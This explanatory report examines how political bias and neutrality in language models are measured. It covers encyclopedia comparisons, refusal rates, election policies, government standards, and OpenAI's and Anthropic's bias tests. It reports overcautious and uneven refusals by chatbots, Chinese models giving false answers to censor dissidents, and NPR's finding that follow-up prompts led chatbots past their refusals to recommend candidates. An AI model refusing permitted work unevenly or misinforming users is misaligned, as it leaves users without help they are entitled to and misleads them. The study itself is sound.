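Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared 1,394 pairs of articles about people who had served in governments around the world. Four language models (Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated each article from "strongly biased against" its subject to "strongly biased in favor". The ideology scores came from political scientists' assessments of each politician's party, so the models didn't have to decide who was left or right. On average, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians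 from economically right-wing parties, and Wikipedia to those from parties that support LGBT equality.

The percentages depend heavily on the judge. DeepSeek called 87% of all the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. But all four judges, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia, found it more biased than the other encyclopedia. The evidence is therefore much stronger for which encyclopedia is more biased than for how biased either one is.

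The judges' instructions defined neutrality using principles based on Wikipedia's policy, which could have given Wikipedia an advantage. To check this, Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs. The judges gave the same rating 86% of the time, and 94% of ratings kept the same direction (for, against or neutral).

This is good evidence that the wording of the instructions made little difference. It is weaker evidence that the judges were independent of Wikipedia, because developers commonly train language models on Wikipedia. A judge may have learned what an encyclopedia should sound like from one of the two it is comparing, and deleting a paragraph from its instructions wouldn't change that. High agreement is also easier to reach when most ratings are "neutral" both times. A more direct check would compare the gap between the encyclopedias with and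 without the definition.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used Wikipedia as the reference point. They compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians, using a text classifier to estimate the probability that each sentence's writer supports conservatives or liberals. An article's lean is the average difference between the two probabilities, and its shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's. In February 2026, 89% of Republican biographies were further right in Grokipedia, by 0.126 on average. Democratic biographies split almost evenly between rightward and leftward shifts, with an average shift of 0.001.

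For 1,022 politicians, Koch and Posztos also had a left–right score based on votes in Congress. In November 2026, a biography's lean rose about twice as steeply with this score in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, with slopes of 0.437 and 0.210. They conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. Their equation for the shift is approximately

$$\text{shift} = 0.067 + 0.227 \times \text{ideology}$$

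where negative ideology scores are liberal. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.30, which is well to the left of centre. A politician at exactly 0 moves 0.067 to the right, so Grokipedia's biographies are shifted to the right as well as stretched. The two effects roughly cancel for the average Democrat and add up for Republicans.

If Grokipedia were the reference point, the same figures would show that Wikipedia compresses the spectrum and shifts it left. The voting scores rank the politicians independently of both encyclopedias, but they can't determine which description is right because they don't show how conservative a fair biography of a conservative should sound.

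Koch and Posztos acknowledge a similar limit in their classifier, which can't distinguish describing a view from sharing it. Wikipedia says that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a bill restricting abortion. Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate", which raises the classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives from almost 0 to almost 1. But someone who opposes DeWine could write the same words, because they describe his position. A check without a language model found that phrases typical of Republican speeches were more common in Grokipedia's Republican biographies, but they would also be more common if the biographies quoted their subjects more often. Koch and Posztos think people would have to label individual sentences to separate the two explanations.

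## Refusal to answer as a neutral position

A developer who can't find a fair mixture of training text, or a fair midpoint between two anchors, can train the model to refuse all contested questions, which seems the simplest way to be neutral. But models rarely refuse all of them, and which ones they refuse can depend on who is asking, what language they use and whom the question is about.

### Reasons to decline and reasons to answer

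If a chatbot declines to say whether abortion should be legal, it expresses no position on abortion. Users can see that it declined, but they may not notice a slant in several paragraphs that look balanced. The developer also doesn't have to choose voters, experts or a midpoint as the neutral reference point. A popular chatbot that takes no side is less likely to sway a close vote.

Developers may also make a model refuse because it makes mistakes. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) tested chatbots on elections and found that Gemini answered only 2% of the prompts. ChatGPT answered most of them but made errors, such as stating that no EU member state makes voting in European elections compulsory. The paper concludes that strict and consistent blocking is the better policy for critical topics until developers have other effective safeguards.

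That argument has become weaker but hasn't disappeared. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* put common voter questions to ChatGPT and Google AI. The chatbots' error rates fell from 8.2% and 6.9% in late 2025 to 0% in early 2026, although many answers were incomplete. But Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a study of seven chatbots that October in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong. It also found that 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A model that often gets deadlines wrong should send people to the election office instead of answering.

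Refusing to answer leaves the user without help, and it can also favour the stronger side in a dispute. Even if refusing every political question were neutral, refusing only some of them might not be.

### Uneven refusals

In Barmettler's Swiss study, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the referendums when given a short summary in German, and on 54% in Romansh. The rate fell to 13% when the researcher supplied the full official text, with arguments for and against. Grok instead refused more often when given the two longer versions of the text in French (50–73%) and German (22–27%), and refused under 9% in every other condition. Mistral refused 42% of the short Romansh versions. So a Swiss citizen could get a vote or a refusal from the same model depending on the language and how much text they pasted in.

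Barmettler told the models to reply with only yes or no, and counted ambiguous or multi-paragraph replies as refusals. In some of its "refusals", Gemini may therefore have explained both sides rather than declined to answer.

Barmettler reports an earlier finding by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh that Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, refused 90% of queries about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. Russian speakers, including the people Putin governs, could learn much less about him from it.

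Refusals in one language can also hide a strong position in another. According to the European Leadership Network, in a test of only seven questions, the Russian company Yandex's chatbot Alice refused 86% of them in English. It refused none in Russian, but endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers. Someone who ran the test only in English would have seen a cautious chatbot and missed the propaganda.

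Refusals can also protect a government. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, many of them about protests and dissidents, and repeated each question 100 times. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36% and Ernie Bot 32%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese models are simply less capable. Pan and Xu accept that their study can't prove regulation caused the refusals, but Chinese law does require companies to restrict such content.

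Some models gave false answers instead of refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time. A tester who counted only refusals would miss false answers, which also withhold information.

Some models have refused requests more often for one political side than for the other. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict the popularity of candidates in the 2024 US election and found that Claude 3 Haiku refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, three older models refused to write disinformation more often when told to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. The models should have refused all of these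 disinformation requests, but by refusing unevenly they gave left-wing propagandists more help.

Refusal rates can also depend on who is asking. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models short biographies of the person asking about a political topic. Llama 3.1 8B refused 29.7% of these requests and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9%. For the two Llama models tested, the refusal rate varied by 8–17 percentage points with the user's ideology or race, but only by 2–6 points with gender, age or education.

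A model that refuses more requests than another can still treat the two sides of a conflict more evenly. *Poli-Bias* (2026) sent models two versions of each request about an international conflict. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 21.1% of requests, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B refused 10.6%. But when GPT-OSS refused one version, it usually refused the other too. It refused only one version in 3.8% of pairs, compared with 12.2% for Qwen. These figures imply that about 9% of GPT-OSS's refusals were one-sided, compared with 58% of Qwen's.

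### What companies do about election questions

In 2024, the main companies' policies tended towards refusal. Google restricted Gemini's responses to election-related queries and applied similar limits to its AI summaries in Search. OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to express political preferences or recommend candidates "even when asked explicitly" (*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, 2026).

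By the 2026 US midterm elections, all three of the companies below wanted their chatbots to give information about elections.

| Company | Information the chatbot provides | Stated approach to political questions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Polling places, registration deadlines and live results in Gemini and Search | Connects users with official data |
| OpenAI | Registration rules, voting locations and live results in ChatGPT | "Objective by default"; no mass-produced campaign messages |
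| Anthropic | Web search, and a banner linking to a non-partisan voting guide | Balanced answers that don't steer the user; no election misinformation |

Google's policy, in Richardson's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026), no longer mentions a general restriction on election questions. OpenAI's policy is in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), and Anthropic's is in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Anthropic also tests for unnecessary refusals by pairing 300 harmful election requests, which Claude should decline, with 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material, which it should fulfil. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude has standing instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions, which leaves open what it should do when a user asks for one. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR found no published midterm policy from Microsoft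 or from SpaceX, which runs Grok.

Chatbots still decline to choose a candidate, but follow-up requests can lead them to recommend one. *‘Who should I vote for?’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes a Democrat in Los Angeles who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, but after she asked for progressive groups' guides and for help with tactical voting, it advised her to vote for Karen Bass as mayor to help stop the Republican.

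Bot Mutiny describes a more systematic test by NPR. Reporters posed as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, a conservative opposed to gun regulations, and an independent worried about the cost of living. Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini all declined at first to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, often including a claim that the user was in a hurry, all except Gemini gave lists to the liberal and the conservative. None of them gave the independent a list.

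The test was small, and OpenAI objected that it was designed to draw out a particular response. Anthropic said that Claude's lists answered the criteria in the prompts, which is a fair point, because matching candidates to a voter's stated views isn't the same as endorsing them. But the independent had also stated a concern and got no list. This may be because abortion and guns divide the parties more clearly than the cost of living does, in which case the service works best for people whose votes are already easy to predict.

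### How to score a missing answer

Refusals make bias harder to measure because a missing answer has no position. Suppose a test has ten items scored from −1 (left) to +1 (right), with the reference point at 0. A model scores +1 on four items and refuses the other six.

| How the tester treats the six refusals | Result |
|---|---|
| Drops them | 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0 |
| Codes them as the midpoint, 0 | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 |
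| Counts them as faults | 6 faults in 10, before checking for slant |
| Allows for any possible answer | Between −0.2 and 1.0 |

The first score describes a model as far right as the scale allows, and the second describes one with a moderate lean. The last row shows how little the tester knows about the average. If all six missing answers were −1, the total would be −2 and the mean −0.2, slightly left.

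If a model answers a share $a$ of the items and its answers average $m$, the score is $m$ when the tester drops refusals and $a \times m$ when the tester codes them as 0. Under the second method, refusing more items moves the score closer to 0, the neutral score. A model that refused nine items and gave the right-wing answer to the tenth would score 0.1 instead of 1. Dropping refusals can hide bias too. A model that leans right on four items and gives balanced answers to six would score 0 if its developer trained it to refuse only those four.

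The midpoint isn't always the reference point, either. If a tester compares a model with the US public of 2014 on whether GM food is safe and codes a refusal as 50% "safe", the refusal counts as 13 points more trusting than that public. People who tick a middle option may hold a moderate view or may be undecided, which *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) gives as another reason to avoid the midpoint on polarising topics. The paper allows models to refuse but doesn't treat refusals as middle answers.

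Many researchers drop refusals from their data. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) filters them out before applying seven bias measures, which include word lists and AI judges, so a refusal can't affect any of the scores. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with European survey respondents, removes every question that at least one model always refused. One of these asked respondents to place themselves on the left–right scale, so the comparison lost its most direct question about political position. *GYROval* (2026) also drops refusals, but repeats its analysis with each missing answer replaced by the most common answer to that item.

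Barmettler handled refusals in several ways in one study. On the Smartvote questionnaire, Barmettler replaced missing answers with the midpoint, and the models still came out left of parliament when other values were used. Four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions were excluded, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 83.6%. In the referendums, Barmettler dropped refusals. Counting Mistral's refusals as no votes would cut its share of yes votes in Romansh from 82% to about 48%.

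These methods all depend on testers recognising refusals. Pan and Xu searched short responses for particular phrases. *Refusal Is Not Scored* used a similar search, which at first missed some responses because they contained curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) sometimes counted a model as refusing when it said it didn't know the politician in question.

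### When one of two responses doesn't engage

With paired requests, the grader doesn't have to place a refusal on a left–right scale, but still has to decide what counts as equal treatment. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of gun control and gets a detailed argument. Another asks for an essay against it and is told that the issue is complex and people disagree. The second response is polite and takes no side, but only the first user got an essay.

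The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the company's usual Claude grader with GPT-5 on a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one had not engaged with the request, while Claude marked the pair down. The graders also disagreed about pairs in which both responses were helpful but one was more persuasive. Their scores differed most for Llama 4.

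Anthropic suggests that the two graders weighted parts of the same instructions differently. The company also couldn't set the same confidence threshold for both, which may have contributed to their disagreement. Claude's verdict better fits the standard of equal treatment, which compares the help each user received. GPT-5's verdict would make sense if the question were whether either response was slanted.

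If the model had refused to write either essay, it would have treated the two users equally but helped neither. Anthropic therefore reports refusals separately from even-handedness. Bruinsma and colleagues likewise treated refusal in their Swedish study as a separate outcome from the five degrees of support or opposition. Refusals made up only 0.9% of responses overall and 0.6% of Gemini's, which suggests that models are much more willing to write about a policy than to vote on it.

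Other testers count refusal as bias. Pan and Xu treat it as a sign of censorship, and Forum AI's experts consider refusing to write from a requested perspective a failure of neutrality. The same refusal could therefore count as neutral if a tester codes it as the midpoint, have no effect on the bias score in the Swedish study, and count as bias under Forum AI's rules.

### When refusal is defensible

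An official at a polling station will explain how to fill in a ballot but won't suggest a candidate, and few people would call this biased or unhelpful. A chatbot can reasonably decline in the same way when someone asks for its personal opinion on abortion or tells it to cast a vote. The user loses little, because they can still get the facts and arguments and decide for themselves.

Refusing to give information is much harder to defend than refusing to take a side. Someone who asks what a referendum would change, which candidates support a rent freeze, or who Liu Xiaobo was isn't asking the model to take a side. If the model isn't reliable enough to answer, it can explain that and link to an official source.

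Requests to match a voter with a candidate fall between the two. If a voter describes their views and asks which candidates share them, the voter has supplied the values and the model only has to compare them with the candidates' records. Answering is reasonable if the model shows its evidence and helps independents and partisans equally. Otherwise it would be fairer to give everyone the same table of the candidates' positions.

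Even a defensible refusal has to be consistent. Gemini had good reason to decline when Barmettler told it to vote yes or no without explanation. But it declined 98% of the time when given a short text and 13% of the time when given a long one, which is much harder to justify because the request for a vote was the same.

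## How companies and governments define and test neutrality

China requires chatbots to refuse some political questions, whereas OpenAI counts a refusal without good reason as political bias. Agencies need written standards to decide whether a model meets its contract, and companies need them to decide whether a model is ready for release. Most of these standards describe how a model should behave but don't state which position on an issue is neutral, so readers have to infer the reference point from the wording.

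### Two principles for American agencies

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Fortune, it bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the White House's budget office, and his memorandum, M-26-04, covers every language model that an agency buys, except for national security systems. It sets out two principles:

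- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

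The first principle uses a reference point close to expert consensus. The second combines several standards. Its ban on intentional judgments resembles what Patten calls neutrality of aim, so a model that picked up a left-wing lean from web pages, without its developer intending it, wouldn't break that part of the rule. The exception for judgments that users can find out about is a disclosure standard. A developer could argue that it permits a partisan model that is labeled as partisan, although the requirement for "nonpartisan tools" seems to forbid one.

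The order also treats the two sides differently. Its original wording is "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), but Vought's version leaves out "such as DEI". According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, the order's definition of bias points to support for the government's own position on contentious issues. May's condition for a neutral voting rule, that swapping the sides should swap the result, is a useful check. A ban on ideological dogmas meets this condition because either party could use it against the other, but a ban that gives one side's programme as its example does not. A later president could reverse that ban's lean by changing the example.

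Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. None of these has to include a test of political bias. An agency may ask for more, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) or the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test, but he sets no pass mark, lists no topics and doesn't define "neutral" or "dogma". Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

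### One department's contract clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns the memorandum into a contract clause. The clause prohibits an AI system from consistently favoring or opposing any "political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, but users can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective.

This requirement is much stricter than the ban on intentional judgments, because it covers what the model does, whatever the developer intended. A bias picked up accidentally from web pages would violate it. The requirement also sets no limit on what counts as a viewpoint. The belief that global warming is mostly natural is a viewpoint, and an accurate model will disfavour it. The same clause requires factual and accurate outputs, so a contractor has to satisfy both requirements without knowing which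 takes priority.

Vought left bias tests optional, but the department makes them compulsory. The contractor has to test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", using pairs of prompts where feasible, and check every year that the system still complies. If the contractor doesn't correct a violation, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. The clause sets no pass mark either, and its call for "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites" leaves it unclear who writes the questions. Whoever writes them will largely determine what counts as neutral. A contractor could choose questions that its model already handles well, and an official could choose topics on which the administration wants a particular answer.

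The clause doesn't yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories. The department says the rules are hard to apply to research and has promised further guidance.

### China's official values

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. They also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system.

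In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a test of whether a model refuses the right questions. A developer prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so whether a refusal counts as correct depends on which list the question is on. Requiring refusals in this way is consistent with Pan and Xu's finding that several Chinese models refuse questions about protests and dissidents far more often than foreign models do.

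The Chinese standard is easier to test than the American one because it has pass marks and an official ideology to compare a model with. It isn't neutral between citizens who support the government and those who oppose it, and isn't meant to be. But its values are vague. Dissidents also appeal to "democracy" and "freedom", so in practice the reference point is how regulators interpret those words.

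China's rules cover services offered to the public, while the American rules cover only what the government buys. But a company may not want to maintain a separate model for government customers, so the American rules can also affect what everyone else gets. Vought lets agencies ask whether a developer has modified a model to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal government. The answer would reveal changes made to comply with Chinese regulations and, if the question is read literally, with those of US states such as California.

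### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the claim that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from American party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five prompts: one neutral, one slightly liberal, one slightly conservative, and two that are emotionally charged, one from each side. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, also graded the responses. It looked for five faults:

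- User invalidation: the model dismisses the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: the model repeats and amplifies the slant of the prompt.
- Personal political expression: the model presents a political opinion as its own.
- Asymmetric coverage: the model emphasises one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer.
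- Political refusal: the model declines to engage without a valid reason.

The reference point is the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote reference responses to illustrate the Spec's idea of objectivity, then used them to develop the grading instructions and check the grader's scores. The results therefore measure how far the models' responses depart from the Spec as it stood in October 2025, and revising the Spec could change the results even if the models stayed the same.

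OpenAI's bias scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. That percentage is measured from zero, a score that even OpenAI's reference responses, its own examples of good answers, didn't reach. If the reference responses averaged 0.05, for example, a fall from 0.107 to 0.075 would be 30% measured from zero but 56% measured from the reference responses, because the gap would shrink from 0.057 to 0.025.

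Unlike the signed average $B$, this score has no direction, so left-wing opinions on some topics can't cancel out right-wing opinions on others. This is an advantage for a developer that wants its model to keep out of politics, but anyone who wants to know which side the model favours has to compare its responses to different prompts.

OpenAI made one such comparison and found that strongly charged liberal prompts pulled the models further from objectivity than strongly charged conservative ones. The models may be more likely to agree with angry liberals, or the liberal prompts may have been more charged, since the prompts on a topic are not mirror images. In the charged liberal example on immigration, the user asks why "we" fund "racist border militarization" while children die. In the conservative one, the user asks why the military isn't making the border safer. The first question invites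 a moral judgment and the second a discussion of policy, so a difference between the responses might come from the questions.

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and spreadsheets. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions.

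### Anthropic's paired requests

A month later, Anthropic published a test of equal treatment. It has 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. The requests in each pair take opposing sides. One might ask for an argument for the Democrats' health policy, and the other for an argument for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

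Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 97%, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Anthropic regards the top four as about equally even-handed. It also counted how often each model acknowledged the opposing view. This is separate from even-handedness, since two equally one-sided essays count as even-handed. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view in 46% of responses and Grok 4 in 34%.

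Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its own app, which included instructions to be even-handed, and tested Grok and Llama with theirs. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic notes that system prompts can make a noticeable difference, so GPT-5's 89% isn't directly comparable with Claude's 95%. Businesses that build their own products on Claude can also replace Anthropic's prompt, so Claude's score may not apply to those products.

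Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed by rewarding responses that fit written character traits, and those traits imply more than one reference point. One trait is that nobody should be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal. This makes readers' perceptions the reference point, as slant ratings do. Anthropic also wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support, which is close to using equal approval as the reference point. Anthropic explained in April 2026 that the principle the test measures, equal depth and rigour for different viewpoints, comes from Claude's constitution, the company's main statement of the model's values.

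At least one trait, avoiding rhetoric that people could use for "political ads or propaganda", conflicts with the test, in which a model loses marks for refusing to write a persuasive political essay. Anthropic's 2026 election policy also lists campaign content among the legitimate requests that Claude should fulfil. The company says it regularly revises the traits, and it may have dropped this one.

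### What a score of 95% means

For each pair $j$, the grader produces a probability $p_j$ that the responses are even-handed. Anthropic counts the pair as a pass if the probability is above 0.5, and reports the share of pairs that pass:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{p_j > 0.5\}$$

Each pair adds 1 to the sum if it passes and 0 if it fails. A model scores 100% if the grader gives all its pairs a probability of 0.55. A model that gets 0.95 on nine pairs out of ten and 0.45 on the tenth scores only 90%, even though most of its probabilities are much higher.

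A score of 95% means that about 68 of the 1,350 pairs failed, but it doesn't show which side the failures favoured. The model could be making occasional errors that favour each side equally, or it could be leaning left consistently on a small share of requests. Forum AI's test gives some reason to suspect the second, since Claude Opus 4.7's non-neutral responses there leaned left about 13 times as often as right.

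The average also gives every pair the same weight. With nine pairs per topic, a model that treated the two sides of the abortion debate unequally every time but passed every other pair would score 99.3%. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. Those weights would have to come from an opinion poll, which the test otherwise doesn't need.

Anthropic also decided how strict the test is. A grader that required words such as "although" to appear in the same place in both responses would pass hardly any pairs, and one that checked only length would miss slanted wording. Anthropic calls its choice a "happy medium". A score of 95% on this test therefore can't be compared with 95% on a stricter one.

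### Newer scores

The models in the original test are now obsolete. In April 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 found the model slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

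The Stochastic Parrot, a website that AI models run, found no published information on the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind the 99%. It then tested the models on 36 mirror-image pairs of its own, graded by models from Alibaba and Google. Sonnet 5.5 passed 35 or 36 of them, depending on the grader, and Haiku 5.5 passed 34 or 35. These results are consistent with a true rate of 99%, but also with one of about 90%, because 36 pairs are too few to distinguish between the two rates.

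If the leading models pass nearly every pair, the test can no longer rank them, though it can still catch a new model that does badly. Part of the rise in scores could come from training models towards the same standard that the test applies. Testing whether models have become more even-handed in general would require new kinds of requests, such as long conversations, because Anthropic's original test examined only one response at a time.

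### The Washington Post's count of arguments

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises the results. The table shows them beside Anthropic's scores for earlier models from the same companies.

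| Company | Even-handed pairs, November 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

The companies come in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But the problem looks much larger by the Post's measure. A newer Claude gave only the left's arguments in 43% of answers to the Post's questions, whereas by Anthropic's measure, Claude treated the two sides alike in 95% of pairs. Both results can be right, because the Post's questions didn't specify whose arguments to include, while in most of Anthropic's tasks the user specifies a side.

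The Post's reference point is an answer with arguments from both sides, which has its own weaknesses. An answer with nine left-leaning arguments and one right-leaning argument would count as more balanced than it is. The last column also makes Grok look better than it should, because it leaves out answers with only right-leaning arguments, and Grok gave more of those than any other model. Some questions may not deserve arguments from both sides. When the models were asked whether the United States should conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying it could strengthen the economy. Including such an argument helps a model's score for balance, but many readers would think worse of the answer for it.

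The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. It also notes that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro opposed the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades. The first remark uses expert opinion and human rights as the reference point, while the second uses public opinion. These reference points can conflict, as they do on rent caps, which most economists reject and most of the public supports.

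The Post also tested Arya, a model from the right-wing social network Gab, which says it built Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles". Half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The model mostly leans left, so Gab's stated intention is a poor guide to its behaviour. Arya would break a rule against intentional partisan judgments because Gab intended it to be conservative, unless Gab's openness excuses it, whereas it would break the Department of Energy's clause by favouring the left.

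Intentions are also hard to establish from outside a company. Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights, which matches Elon Musk's public stance. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone deliberately changed Grok's output on that topic. That may be true, but the answers alone can't prove it. An agency enforcing Vought's ban on intentional judgments would need evidence from inside the company.

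### What equal treatment detects and what it misses

Paired requests are good at detecting unequal help. In The Stochastic Parrot's test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was asked to write an email to a neighbour. It refused the Republican version 7 times out of 10 and the Democratic version once. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 50. A questionnaire about the model's opinions wouldn't have shown this gap, and the tester didn't need to decide which party was right.

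A model that helps equally with essays on both sides of an issue may still give a one-sided answer to a direct question. It could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty, then tell everyone who asks for its view that the death penalty should be abolished. Anthropic's test includes some requests for opinions, but the grader compares the quality of the two responses rather than the positions in them.

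Voters sometimes ask a model whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that these requests made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week, or a few dozen at most in its sample of 250,000. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures than on prominent contests. Voters usually know least about the minor contests, so a lean in the model's choices could influence them more there.

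Treating both sides equally can also misrepresent the evidence when it is stronger on one side, as in the example of drug decriminalisation and the war on drugs. If one user asks for research showing that GM food is safe and another asks for research showing that it is dangerous, a model could pass the test by overstating the weak case or leaving out part of the strong one. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic, but the test's three measures (even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals) don't cover factual accuracy.

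Tests that include accuracy give much harsher results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in Forum AI's study, 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed only on bias or sources. The 90% figure doesn't measure political bias alone, because an accurate, even-handed answer that cited a poor source would also have failed.

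### When companies grade themselves

OpenAI wrote the prompts, reference responses and grading instructions, and used its own model as the grader. Anthropic did much the same with Claude. Both companies have a commercial interest in the results. Federal contracts now depend on neutrality, and Fortune reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that pressure on companies to please officials by making their chatbots more conservative would undermine trust in them. A company under that pressure could change its test as well as its model.

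Anthropic's grader ranked Google's and xAI's models above Claude, which is some evidence that it didn't simply favour its own company. Anthropic also had other models regrade a sample of the responses. GPT-5's grades matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's on whether a pair of responses was even-handed 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1's matched 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

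Some of the 92% agreement is expected by chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. The real graders agreed more often than that, but they still disagreed about Llama 4, where they differed on how to score responses that don't engage. Models agree with each other more than people do, but this may be because they learned from similar text. If so, a bias they share wouldn't show up as disagreement.

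Publishing the materials is a better safeguard. OpenAI released a simplified version of its grading instructions and a few sample prompts, which is enough to understand the test but not to repeat it. Anthropic released its dataset and full grading instructions, so others can check its figures, including a correction it made eleven days after publication. The correction raised the reported share of Sonnet 4.5's responses that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%, which moved the model from behind Grok 4 and Llama 4 to just ahead of both.

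Three outside organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation, are also helping Anthropic review how its models handle free expression and politics. A government buyer could go further and run the published test itself on the product it is about to buy. The contractor may have replaced the instructions Claude had when it scored 95%, and only a test of the finished product would show what difference that made.
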